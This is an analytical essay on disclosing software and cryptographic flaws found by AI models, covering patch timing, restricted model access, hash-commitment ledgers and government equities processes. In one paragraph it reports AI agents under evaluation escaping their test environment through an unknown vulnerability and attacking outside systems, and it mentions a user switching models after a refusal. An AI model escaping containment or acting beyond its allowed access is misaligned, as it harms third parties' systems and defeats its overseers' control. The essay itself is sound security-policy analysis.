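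Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Many of the code changes referred to a GitHub security advisory, which made them easy for him or anyone else to find. Copying a fix to a release is mostly manual work, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label that should start the copying automatically, but nobody applies it or the automation doesn't work. Small teams tend to work on features instead.

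A fix missing from a release can be worse than a late one, because users who installed the update have no reason to look further. Maintainers could catch most of these cases by running the proof of concept against the finished release as well as the main code. For the image library, that means opening the oversized picture with the package users will download. Distributions could run the same test on their own packages before calling the flaw fixed.

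### Quiet fixes and batches

Linux kernel developers have often fixed flaws in public without drawing attention to them, hoping the fixes go unnoticed among many other changes while people update their machines. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how this failed in the spring. Hyunwoo Kim noticed that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were incomplete, and shared another patch in public but told only a closed list of security engineers why it mattered. Someone else recognized what the patch was for and made that public.

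The essay also reports a quick test of whether models could do the same. Given only the changed lines, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the change as definitely a security fix, ChatGPT as probably one and Claude Opus 4.7 as probably not one. Each model had one try, and the test included no ordinary changes for comparison. A useful detector also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of security fixes and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary changes. In a project with 10 security fixes among 1,000 changes a month, it flags about 59 changes, and only nine are security fixes. If the flood raises the number of security fixes to 100 of those 1,000 changes, it flags 135 and 90 are security fixes, so releasing a fix quietly does less to hide it.

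Fixing a vulnerability quietly also hurts the people who would have acted on an announcement. Keeping a fix quiet makes sense only for a short time before its release, and the advisory should come out with the release.

Maintainers also have to choose between releasing each fix immediately and saving several for one release. If fixes enter the public code evenly through the month, they wait 15 days on average for a monthly release and three and a half days for a weekly one, and anyone can read them during that wait. Batching suits Microsoft better than an open-source project, because Microsoft's code changes stay private until the update comes out. But users have to test and install every release, and they may stop keeping up with a project that ships daily. An open-source project could release fixes for low-risk flaws on a regular schedule and fixes for serious flaws as soon as they pass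 their tests. Microsoft already makes a similar exception for the most critical flaws and for those under attack.

### Updating automatically or testing first

The risk of breaking something was the most common reason for postponing a fix (28%), followed by lack of time (22%), according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Linux Foundation researchers surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects in the summer of 2026. Of those surveyed, 83% were concerned about the work that comes with a high volume of updates, but only 44% felt prepared for it. Of the teams with a dedicated role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. The teams with that role may simply have more money, so creating it elsewhere might not have the same effect.

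The fear of breakage is reasonable. As Trail of Bits found, even patches that had passed expert review caused regressions in a noticeable share of cases. Testing for *d* days is worth the delay as long as

*d* < (*b* · *O*) / (*h* · *L*)

Here *b* is the chance that the update breaks something important, *O* is the cost of the resulting outage, *h* is the daily chance that an attacker uses the flaw against the organization, and *L* is the loss if that happens. In an invented example, an update has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 outage, so testing it first saves $1,000 on average. If an attack would cost $2 million and has a 0.05% chance of happening each day, each day of delay also has an expected cost of $1,000, so testing is worthwhile for at most one day. For an internal machine with a tenth of that daily risk, the limit is ten days. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily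 risk rises to 1%, the limit falls to about 70 minutes. Testing doesn't catch every breakage, so the real limits are lower.

Most personal devices should update automatically, because their owners won't test updates. A company can update a small group of machines first, then the others a day later unless something breaks.

Software developers have a further reason to wait, because attackers sometimes take over a maintainer's account and publish a malicious release. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) lists two self-spreading campaigns of this kind, Shai-Hulud in September 2025 and Miasma in June 2026. Many developers therefore use a cooldown, which means they don't install a new release until it is a few days old. LWN reports an estimate that this cuts exposure to such attacks by 80–90%. Malicious releases could still be caught early if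 every developer waited, because security companies and the sites that host packages have their own reasons to check new releases. In September 2026, Willison called cooldowns probably the best available defense.

A cooldown of seven days also delays a security fix by seven days. Developers can make an exception for releases that fix a published vulnerability, after checking that the advisory is genuine. The exception works only if the advisory comes out on time. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, these developers still wait seven days for the fix.

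### Microsoft's October release

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to the security news site Krebs on Security. It bundles its Windows fixes into one cumulative update for each version, so companies don't have to study each flaw, which none could do at this volume. They mostly choose which machines to update first.

An invented company with 2,000 laptops and a few dozen servers would begin by removing every product it doesn't use. Suppose that leaves 900 flaws, covered by five updates. The company looks for the most urgent flaw in each update and puts the updates in this order:

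| Update | Most urgent flaw | Install within |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Score 7.5, reachable from the internet, attackers using it | Hours |
| Laptops | Score 7.0, gives a local user full control, attackers using it | 3 days |
| Remote-access server | Score 8.8, reachable from the internet, no known attacks | 3 days |
| Office programs | Score 7.8, needs someone to open a file, no known attacks | 7 days |
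| Internal database | Score 9.8, reachable only from inside, no known attacks | 14 days |

The database comes last despite having the highest score, because the score measures how bad an attack could be, not how likely it is. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) likewise recommends weighing evidence of exploitation, exposure and the effect on the business. If the mail server has a 10% chance of being attacked that week and an attack would cost $1 million, waiting a week costs $100,000 on average. If the database has a 0.1% chance and an attack would cost $3 million, waiting costs $3,000.

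The main public source for such evidence is a list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It held 1,807 entries on November 30, 2026, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. CISA has ordered federal agencies to fix the highest-risk listed flaws on publicly exposed systems within 72 hours. CrowdSec's *How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS* (2026) treats this rule as a sign of how much the first days matter. The company should also check the European Union's list. Of the 72 flaws on both lists, the EU listed 16 first and CISA none.

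CrowdSec, which collects live attack data, proposes also ranking flaws by what attackers are doing today. It gives Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 flaw with a severity score of 10, only 3 on its own scale. Such a ranking helps a company decide which of two new flaws to fix first. But a company that still has Log4Shell on an exposed server should fix it immediately, because a single attacker still using the flaw could compromise the server.

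Evidence of an attack is a good reason to install an update sooner, but a lack of evidence is a weak reason to postpone one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of them, and it built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do. The company that runs the database should therefore keep the 14-day limit for it even if nobody reports an attack, and check the lists every day in the meantime. If attacks on the flaw appear on day 4, the administrators should install the update that day, or cut off access to the database until they can.

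## What AI companies withhold, and how outsiders can check

Operators rely on what finders publish to decide which update to install first, and AI companies publish only part of what they know. A company can hide that a flaw exists, announce it without the technical details, or explain it fully but withhold the working exploit. It can also withhold the model that found the flaw, so that nobody else can run the same search.

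| What the company holds back | Who decides | Rule in late 2026 | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw's existence | The finder | Anthropic names the project when the disclosure window closes; Project Zero names the product within a week of its report | The maintainer, but not users, who don't know about the flaw |
| Technical details | The finder, after talking to the maintainer | Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch, or 30 from January 2027; OpenAI usually asks the maintainer's permission | The maintainer |
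| A working exploit | The finder | Anthropic's ledger publishes only a fingerprint of the proof of concept | The maintainer, in private |
| The model | The AI company | The company's own judgment of the risk and of its safeguards | Partners, customers and legislators, informally |

Keeping an exploit private does ordinary users very little harm, because they need only the fix. A maintainer may need the exploit to confirm the flaw, as OpenSSL's engineers did, but the finder can send it privately. Withholding a model is a much bigger decision, because it determines who can use it to search their own code.

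### Who gets the model

About 50 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in May 2026. Anthropic chose the initial partners because they build and maintain software that many others depend on, so one repair protects many users. These partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

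The criterion makes sense, but it favors large companies. Quartz reported that community and regional banks had no direct access, although some learned of findings from bigger banks that had it.

At first the partners also had to keep their findings inside the program. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes partners as reporting findings to Anthropic rather than to other defenders. On a literal reading of those terms, a partner bank that found the oversized-picture flaw in the image library could have told Anthropic, but not the volunteer who maintains the library or another bank that uses it.

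Anthropic said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part. Those are good reasons for a company to keep quiet about unfixed flaws in its own systems, but weaker ones when the flaw is in software that thousands of others run.

In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners may say they belong to Glasswing and share findings, tools and code with almost anyone, including regulators, maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* connects the change to criticism that the old terms left smaller organizations exposed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organization from warning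 others about urgent risks. Anthropic had begun sending partners the new terms the week before, so his letter can't have caused the change by itself.

The new terms allow partners to share findings but don't oblige them to, so a small bank still depends on the goodwill of a larger one. Anthropic could require partners to tell the maintainer of any shared software within, say, seven days of confirming a flaw, and let them decide what else to share.

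Critics cited by The Next Web object that the same 40 to 50 organizations still see the findings first. Wider sharing only partly addresses this objection. If JPMorgan tells others about a flaw in a common library, a small bank can install the fix, but it still needs a capable model to find flaws in the software its own staff wrote. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers a partial substitute by letting security professionals use its public models without some of the usual restrictions.

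On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities at first. This lets many more people use the model for ordinary work than Anthropic's approach of restricting access to Mythos Preview itself, but it relies on safeguards that some users will try to get around.

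Google has published less about access. Other projects have received reports and patches from its Big Sleep and CodeMender agents, but their maintainers have not been able to run the agents themselves. As a Glasswing partner, Google also has access to a competitor's restricted model. None of the three companies seems to let rejected applicants appeal to anyone outside the company.

Withholding a model also doesn't protect anyone if the model escapes by itself. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attacked several systems, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

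### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model helps defenders only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test on browser flaws, the two models were only about eight exploits apart if both had 410 attempts, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

GLM 5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at building exploits. A company that always restricts its newest model may therefore keep a lead indefinitely. But the lead doesn't keep any particular flaw hidden for long, because by August a free model may be able to find a flaw that Mythos Preview could find in April.

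Other estimates are also in months. Lbath and colleagues graded evidence from real software and found that open-weight models matched the autonomy of earlier restricted systems within months for discovering and validating vulnerabilities, but they did not find the same for patching. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a joint statement that the timeline for AI-enabled attacks was months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On August 27, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Some of those companies have a reason to sound urgent because they sell security products, but the arrival of GLM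 5.3 in the same month suggests they weren't exaggerating by much.

A simple calculation shows what defenders can do with a short lead. Suppose a restricted model finds flaws at a steady rate, the lead lasts *L* months, and each flaw takes *T* months from discovery to an installed fix. The share of those flaws that users are safe from when the lead ends is

(*L* − *T*) / *L*

With a four-month lead and three months per fix, that is 25%. Cutting the time per fix to one month raises it to 75%, as does extending the lead to a year while fixes still take three months. A company can't do much to slow its competitors by eight months, but it can spend money on triage, patches and maintainers' time.

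The formula leaves out a benefit and a drawback of the delay. Attackers lack the model for four months, which helps even users who never get a fix in time, but defenders outside the program lack it too. Safeguards on public models can similarly deny defenders help. After Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy, he switched to another model, as an attacker could have done.

I think a short restriction is worth it, but the case for it gets weaker every month. A company could state in advance what would end the restriction. For example, it could open the model to any vetted defender as soon as a free model scores within a few points of it on a public benchmark. Under that rule, Mythos Preview would have opened to many more defenders in August.

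### Proving that a secret finding exists

Outsiders can't read a report on an unfixed flaw, but they can check later that the finder already had it. Anthropic makes this possible with hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint, or to create two documents with the same fingerprint. With SHA-3-512, the function Anthropic uses, finding such a pair would take around 2^256 attempts.

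For the image library, the procedure described by Anthropic (2026) would go like this:

1. Anthropic writes the finding as a JSON document, a standard text format for labelled data. The document gives the project, the exact code version, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It also contains a separate fingerprint of the oversized picture, but not the picture itself. The labels are in alphabetical order with no spaces between them, so the same content always produces the same file.
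2. Anthropic computes the hash, which is 128 characters long in the usual notation, and publishes it in its ledger with the date. At this point the ledger shows nothing else about the finding.
3. When Anthropic reports the flaw to the volunteer, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The library's name stays secret.
4. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the name, the type of flaw and the original document. A reader downloads the document, computes its hash and compares the result with the one in the ledger.

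A shortened, invented version of the document might be:

```json
{"bug_class":"integer overflow","project":"image library","title":"Oversized picture writes outside reserved memory"}
```

An attacker could crack a document this short by hashing thousands of guesses about projects and types of flaw until one matched. The real documents contain long descriptions and the fingerprint of the proof of concept, which nobody could guess.

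The reader in step 4 can run `openssl dgst -sha3-512 finding.json` on an ordinary computer. If the hashes match, Anthropic had written exactly that document when it made the commitment, so it can't have later added a detail from the maintainer's fix or changed its first severity rating. If an outside firm later revises the severity rating, the public page shows both the new rating and the sealed one.

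But the hash doesn't prove the date, because Anthropic runs the site and writes the dates. Independent proof requires a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and anyone who keeps old copies can also check whether it has removed any.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the flaw is important or new. A company could commit to thousands of trivial bugs, and every hash would verify. Someone else may already have reported the same flaw. More than a quarter of the hashes in Anthropic's November ledger were marked as duplicates or withdrawn, so they didn't represent separate, active findings.

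Above all, outsiders can't tell from hashes what a company left out. In November, Anthropic's ledger had only about one entry for every five candidate vulnerabilities its models had produced. The ledger also covers only Anthropic's own search of open-source code, so it leaves out the more than ten thousand serious flaws that Glasswing partners had found by May. If a company withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, and have to take the company's word for why it was withdrawn.

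### "Trust us"

Bruce Schneier made the best-known complaint about this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 8, 2026). He found the figures "fishy" because Mythos had found so many flaws and maintainers had fixed so few. He called it a big problem that Anthropic refused to release details and just asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

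A commenter on his blog replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the unreleased data. But some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, found that other models identified some of the same bugs but couldn't finish turning them into exploits. So Schneier may be partly right about finding flaws, but Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in exploiting them.

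Anthropic argues that publishing details of unfixed flaws would endanger users, and says it will disclose much more once people have installed the patches. That is a good reason to withhold a description of the oversized picture, but not to withhold statistics. Anthropic has said that Mythos built a working exploit on the first attempt in over 83% of cases, yet Mythos Preview managed only 14% on the browser benchmark. The two tests must have used very different flaws. A plain description of the 83% test would let readers judge what the figure means without helping an attacker.

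Outsiders can also check an AI company's claims against its partners' own accounts, which the looser terms make easier to publish. In May, Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. In its own account, according to Computing, Cloudflare also warned of many false positives that needed human review, especially in C and C++ code. Both statements can be true, but a maintainer of a C library would want to know about those false positives.

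An independent auditor could check more without publishing any flaws. To estimate what share of Anthropic's unreviewed candidates are real, the auditor would need a random sample of about 385, which gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points. The outside firms reviewed about 20 candidates a day between August and November, so at that rate they could review the sample in less than three weeks. Anthropic could commit to the full list of candidates with a hash before the auditor draws the sample, so that it couldn't drop embarrassing ones afterwards. The auditor would also have to compare the list with the scanning system's logs, because the hash would still verify if Anthropic had left candidates off the list from the start.

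The firms that already review Anthropic's findings could do the checking, but Anthropic pays them and chooses what they see. An auditor would need to pick the sample and have the right to publish the result, even a bad one.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Secrecy about a software flaw has a natural end, because somebody eventually releases a fix, but there may be no such end for a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

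Changing three lines of code fixes the image library, but a program that correctly uses a weakened algorithm has no faulty line to fix. Its developers have to replace the algorithm, and every program it communicates with has to support the replacement. The companies want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms that are designed to withstand future quantum computers and that the companies say do not share the weaknesses. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would run out in early March, so even these two companies, which have ample money and are moving quickly, might not finish in time.

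The US government had already given two rather different messages on December 2. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which gathers intelligence and protects classified systems, separately told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a mathematician who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

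The messages are more compatible than they seem. Replacing cryptography takes years, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted data to read later. If they record a file that a hospital sends today and must keep private for ten years, an attack that becomes practical in five years will expose it. Keeping the method secret may delay the attack, but only new cryptography will protect files sent in the future.

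Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from the US through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. The agency kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that the dates were not optional. In the US, an executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems and 2035 for the rest, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

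NIST, which also sets civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement late on December 3. It promised a faster schedule for retiring old algorithms but didn't name any. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST didn't link to the statement from its home page and that, as far as he knows, the experts who understand the discovery are sworn to secrecy. He fears that people without solid information will rush their upgrades and take important systems down.

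Outsiders started guessing at once. The NSA's guidance told operators to look for several algorithms, including any elliptic curve except two large ones. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects used in much of today's encryption and many digital signatures. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery might weaken the common 256-bit curves. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, drew a similar conclusion and then heard from a source he trusts that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use that word for any algorithm that is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice.

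The guesses may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the algorithms on the NSA's list had been approved for national security systems anyway, and that the guidance doesn't describe them as broken. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Prince's advice to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, an older and equally common method, are affected. Valsorda had noticed that the guidance did not single out RSA.

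Withholding the method is clearly right for now, because almost nobody except an attacker could act on it in time. Withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to justify. Operators need the names to decide which systems to move first, even though most should move to the same new standards whichever algorithm is affected. An operator who believes Prince will order the work differently from one who believes Valsorda. Confirming the names would also help a well-funded attacker decide where to search, but attackers can already use the guesses for that, so secrecy now offers less protection than it did on December 1. A reasonable compromise would be for the companies and NIST to set a date for releasing the names, even if they keep the method secret for years.

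The companies cannot count on staying years ahead. They acknowledge that labs outside the US are also doing research, and two of the companies found weaknesses separately, though they don't say whether these were the same ones. Schneier, commenting on a report that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop work on breaking cryptography, thought stopping would help "for a few months", until open models catch up. The joint statement defends such testing because it gives defenders time. If the companies stopped, defenders would lose that warning and others could still continue the research.

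### Letting a few outsiders look

Anthropic has published cryptographic results when they put no system in use at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published July 28, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. On November 30, after two weeks of rumors that AI had broken widely used encryption, the company released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper described a new quantum attack and the other three supported the security of lattice-based systems.

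Outside experts helped calm those rumors. On November 16, Anthropic had sent the lattice results to several cryptographers in the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published its assessment the day the papers came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the current standards, and recommended continuing the move to those standards. Two weeks of private review were enough for the group to give the public a useful answer that didn't rely on Anthropic's summary.

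A group like this could review the December findings too, but its independence is still uncertain. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, counted 21 members from universities and industry, serving in a personal capacity. A security engineer at Anthropic announced the group but said it was not Anthropic's. The group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The underlying problem, as Soghoian describes it, is that experts who speak out may lose access to the most important event in their field.

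Reviewers could also test a secret attack without learning how it works. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone can check a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. A subtle speedup is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the company's claim.

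To check a claimed speedup, the reviewers could set a smaller problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret method cuts the work of breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100, still far too many to carry out. On a 120-bit test curve, the usual method takes about 2^60 steps. If the secret method reduces the exponent by the same proportion, it takes about 2^47 steps, roughly 8,000 times fewer. The reviewers generate key pairs on several such curves, keep the private keys secret and measure how much computing the company needs to recover them. A success would show that the method works on small curves, though its advantage might grow or shrink at full size.

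The reviewers and the company should agree on terms before the reviewers see the withheld results. The reviewers could promise to protect the method and the names, and the company could promise to let them publish answers to a few set questions: whether the finding is valid, whether it affects systems in use, and whether the official migration dates leave enough time. Neither the company nor the government should be able to veto those answers or remove a reviewer for giving an unwelcome one. The joint statement contains no hash of the withheld results, but the companies could publish one now, and reviewers who had seen the documents could confirm that it matched.

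## What governments keep, and what they must be told

A government that learns of an unfixed flaw can tell the maintainer, or stay quiet and use it to break into other people's systems. The United States and Britain have published procedures for making this choice. China and the European Union legally require companies to report certain flaws to the authorities. Most of these rules date from when people found flaws one by one. AI companies now know of thousands. The two companies that found the weaknesses in cryptography announced in December told the US government before they told the public.

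### How US agencies decide

The US procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An equity is an agency's stake in a flaw, such as the NSA's interest in using it to spy or the Treasury's interest in protecting banks. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA attack tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the calls for openness that followed. The government responded on November 15, 2017 with a public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017).

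A review starts when the government learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known. Under the charter, a flaw is publicly known as soon as the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. The agency that knows of the flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and those with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If any of them objects, their experts get seven business days to settle the matter before it goes to the Equities Review Board.

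The board meets monthly. Its members come from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense (now called War). The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense.

Its criteria fall into four groups:

- Defense: how many people use the product, what an attacker needs and gains, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix.
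- Operations: what the flaw is worth for intelligence, law enforcement or the military, and whether another method would do.
- Commerce: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- Foreign relations: how other countries would react.

Disclosure is the default unless an agency has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or limiting how agencies may use it. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose, the vendor should hear within seven business days if possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider once a year.

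Flaws covered by agreements with partners, or tied to sensitive operations, can bypass the board. The details are in a classified annex. The agency reports these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are.

The government doesn't seem to have published a replacement for the charter. The White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, who directed the process, in 2018, but the charter allows for an equivalent successor. Congress then required annual reports on the process, with some figures unclassified. According to the figures for fiscal year 2023, agencies disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which they had kept in earlier years. The figures don't include the number of flaws agencies still held. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't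 mention the process.

Michael Daniel, President Obama's White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues that the flood of flaws found by AI requires changes (Daniel, 2026, *After the Flood*). Simple arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose agencies using AI models submit 1,000 flaws a month and disagree about one in ten. A board that meets for four hours a month would have less than two and a half minutes for each dispute. It would have to decide by category or have most flaws reported to vendors automatically.

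### Britain's process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its own process in November 2018. The process also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and a board that includes other departments takes the harder cases. A committee under the head of the NCSC oversees both groups, and the Foreign Secretary can make the final decision in exceptional cases. The decision depends mainly on whether anyone can fix the flaw, how badly the agencies need it, and how much harm it could do to British users. GCHQ reviews a decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

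The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so defenders and spies work for the same organization. The US board includes departments that don't spy, such as Commerce and Energy, which should give users' interests more weight. Britain has the stronger outside check, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who reviews the work of the intelligence agencies, can examine the decisions afterwards. The American annual reports go to congressional committees but don't involve regular independent review of individual cases.

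Britain also exempts flaws that a partner country has already reviewed and shared. If the NSA keeps a flaw after a US review and passes it to GCHQ, British officials don't have to consider whether British users would be better off with a fix. GCHQ may also exempt flaws in products that nobody supports any more, since no vendor would fix them.

### When an AI company or its model finds the flaw

Equities processes bind government agencies, not companies. If Anthropic finds the oversized-picture flaw in the image library and tells the volunteer maintainer, the flaw counts as publicly known under the US charter, even during a strict embargo, so an agency that hears about it afterwards has nothing to submit. Telling the maintainer first gets the repair started, but the charter doesn't forbid agencies from using such a flaw before the fix comes out.

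Whether the charter applies is less clear if the company tells an agency first. The government has then learned of a flaw unknown to the vendor, which fits the charter's statement of purpose, but the charter's definition of "newly discovered" refers to flaws that the government discovers. In practice, much may depend on which agency the company tells. CISA runs a disclosure program to get reports to vendors, while the NSA has its own reason to withhold them. A company can avoid the problem by telling the maintainer at the same time.

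The government can ask a company to delay publication, but neither the charter nor the June order lets it require a delay. A company might still hesitate to refuse, especially if the government had recently acted against it. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026 over security worries, then relented weeks later. AI companies could make requests to delay publication easier to judge by publishing how many they receive and grant, without naming the flaws.

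When an agency uses a company's model to find a flaw, the government has clearly made the discovery and the charter should apply. The June order makes this more likely. It created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify.

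Such access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and someone might argue that these terms bring a flaw under the exception for partner agreements. This is an inference, because the annex that defines the exception is secret. But contract terms have kept a flaw out of review before. In 2016 the FBI paid for a method of unlocking an iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. To avoid this problem, a developer could state in its agreement that nothing in it stops an agency from telling a vendor about a flaw.

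A 30-day head start also gives agencies less of an advantage than it seems to. On day 31 the partners get the same model, and some of them will use it to search the same software. Flaws that the model finds easily will probably not stay secret for much longer, so the government would gain little by not disclosing them.

### A flaw in a popular router

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in the software of a router that ten million American homes and small offices use. The flaw lets anyone on the internet take over the router without a password. A foreign spy service hides the origin of its attacks by sending them through hacked routers of the same model, so the NSA could use the flaw to watch those attacks.

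Most of the defensive criteria favor disclosure. The router is common, an attacker needs no prior access, and the flaw does serious harm by itself. Few owners would notice an intruder or know how to turn off the vulnerable feature. The manufacturer still supports the router and could fix the flaw. But one router in five never installs updates, and attackers could work out the flaw from the published fix and use it against those routers.

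The operational value is high, though the NSA has a second, less reliable way to watch the spy service. If the secret came out, the manufacturer would be furious and its foreign customers might buy elsewhere. Allies use the same router and would ask why nobody had warned them. The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so the board has to debate how much each one matters.

The chance of rediscovery alone can change the answer. If the agency keeps the flaw until its annual review, every router is exposed from the day somebody else finds it. If it discloses the flaw immediately, the manufacturer might release a fix on day 60. Suppose four in five routers install it at once and the rest stay exposed for the other 305 days of the year. The table gives the average number of days that year a router is open to someone other than the agency, using RAND's yearly rediscovery rate and the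 two assumed rates from the discussion of deadlines.

| Yearly rediscovery | Kept for a year | Disclosed on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 11 days | 61 days |
| 50% (assumed) | 102 days | 64 days |
| 90% (assumed) | 222 days | 71 days |

At RAND's rate, keeping the flaw exposes owners less during the year than disclosing it would, even without counting its intelligence value. Above a yearly rate of about a third, disclosure exposes them less. A decision to keep this flaw could therefore have been defensible in 2017 but be wrong today.

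The comparison is biased toward secrecy in one important way. Nearly all the exposure after disclosure falls on routers that never update, and keeping the flaw secret only postpones that harm until the secret gets out, although some owners will have replaced their routers by then. Owners who do update are better off with disclosure at every rate. At RAND's rate, their exposure is about a third of a day instead of 11 days. But the table, like the earlier calculation for deadlines, also treats discovery by one other party as being as dangerous as full publication, which biases it toward disclosure.

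### The agencies' case for keeping some flaws

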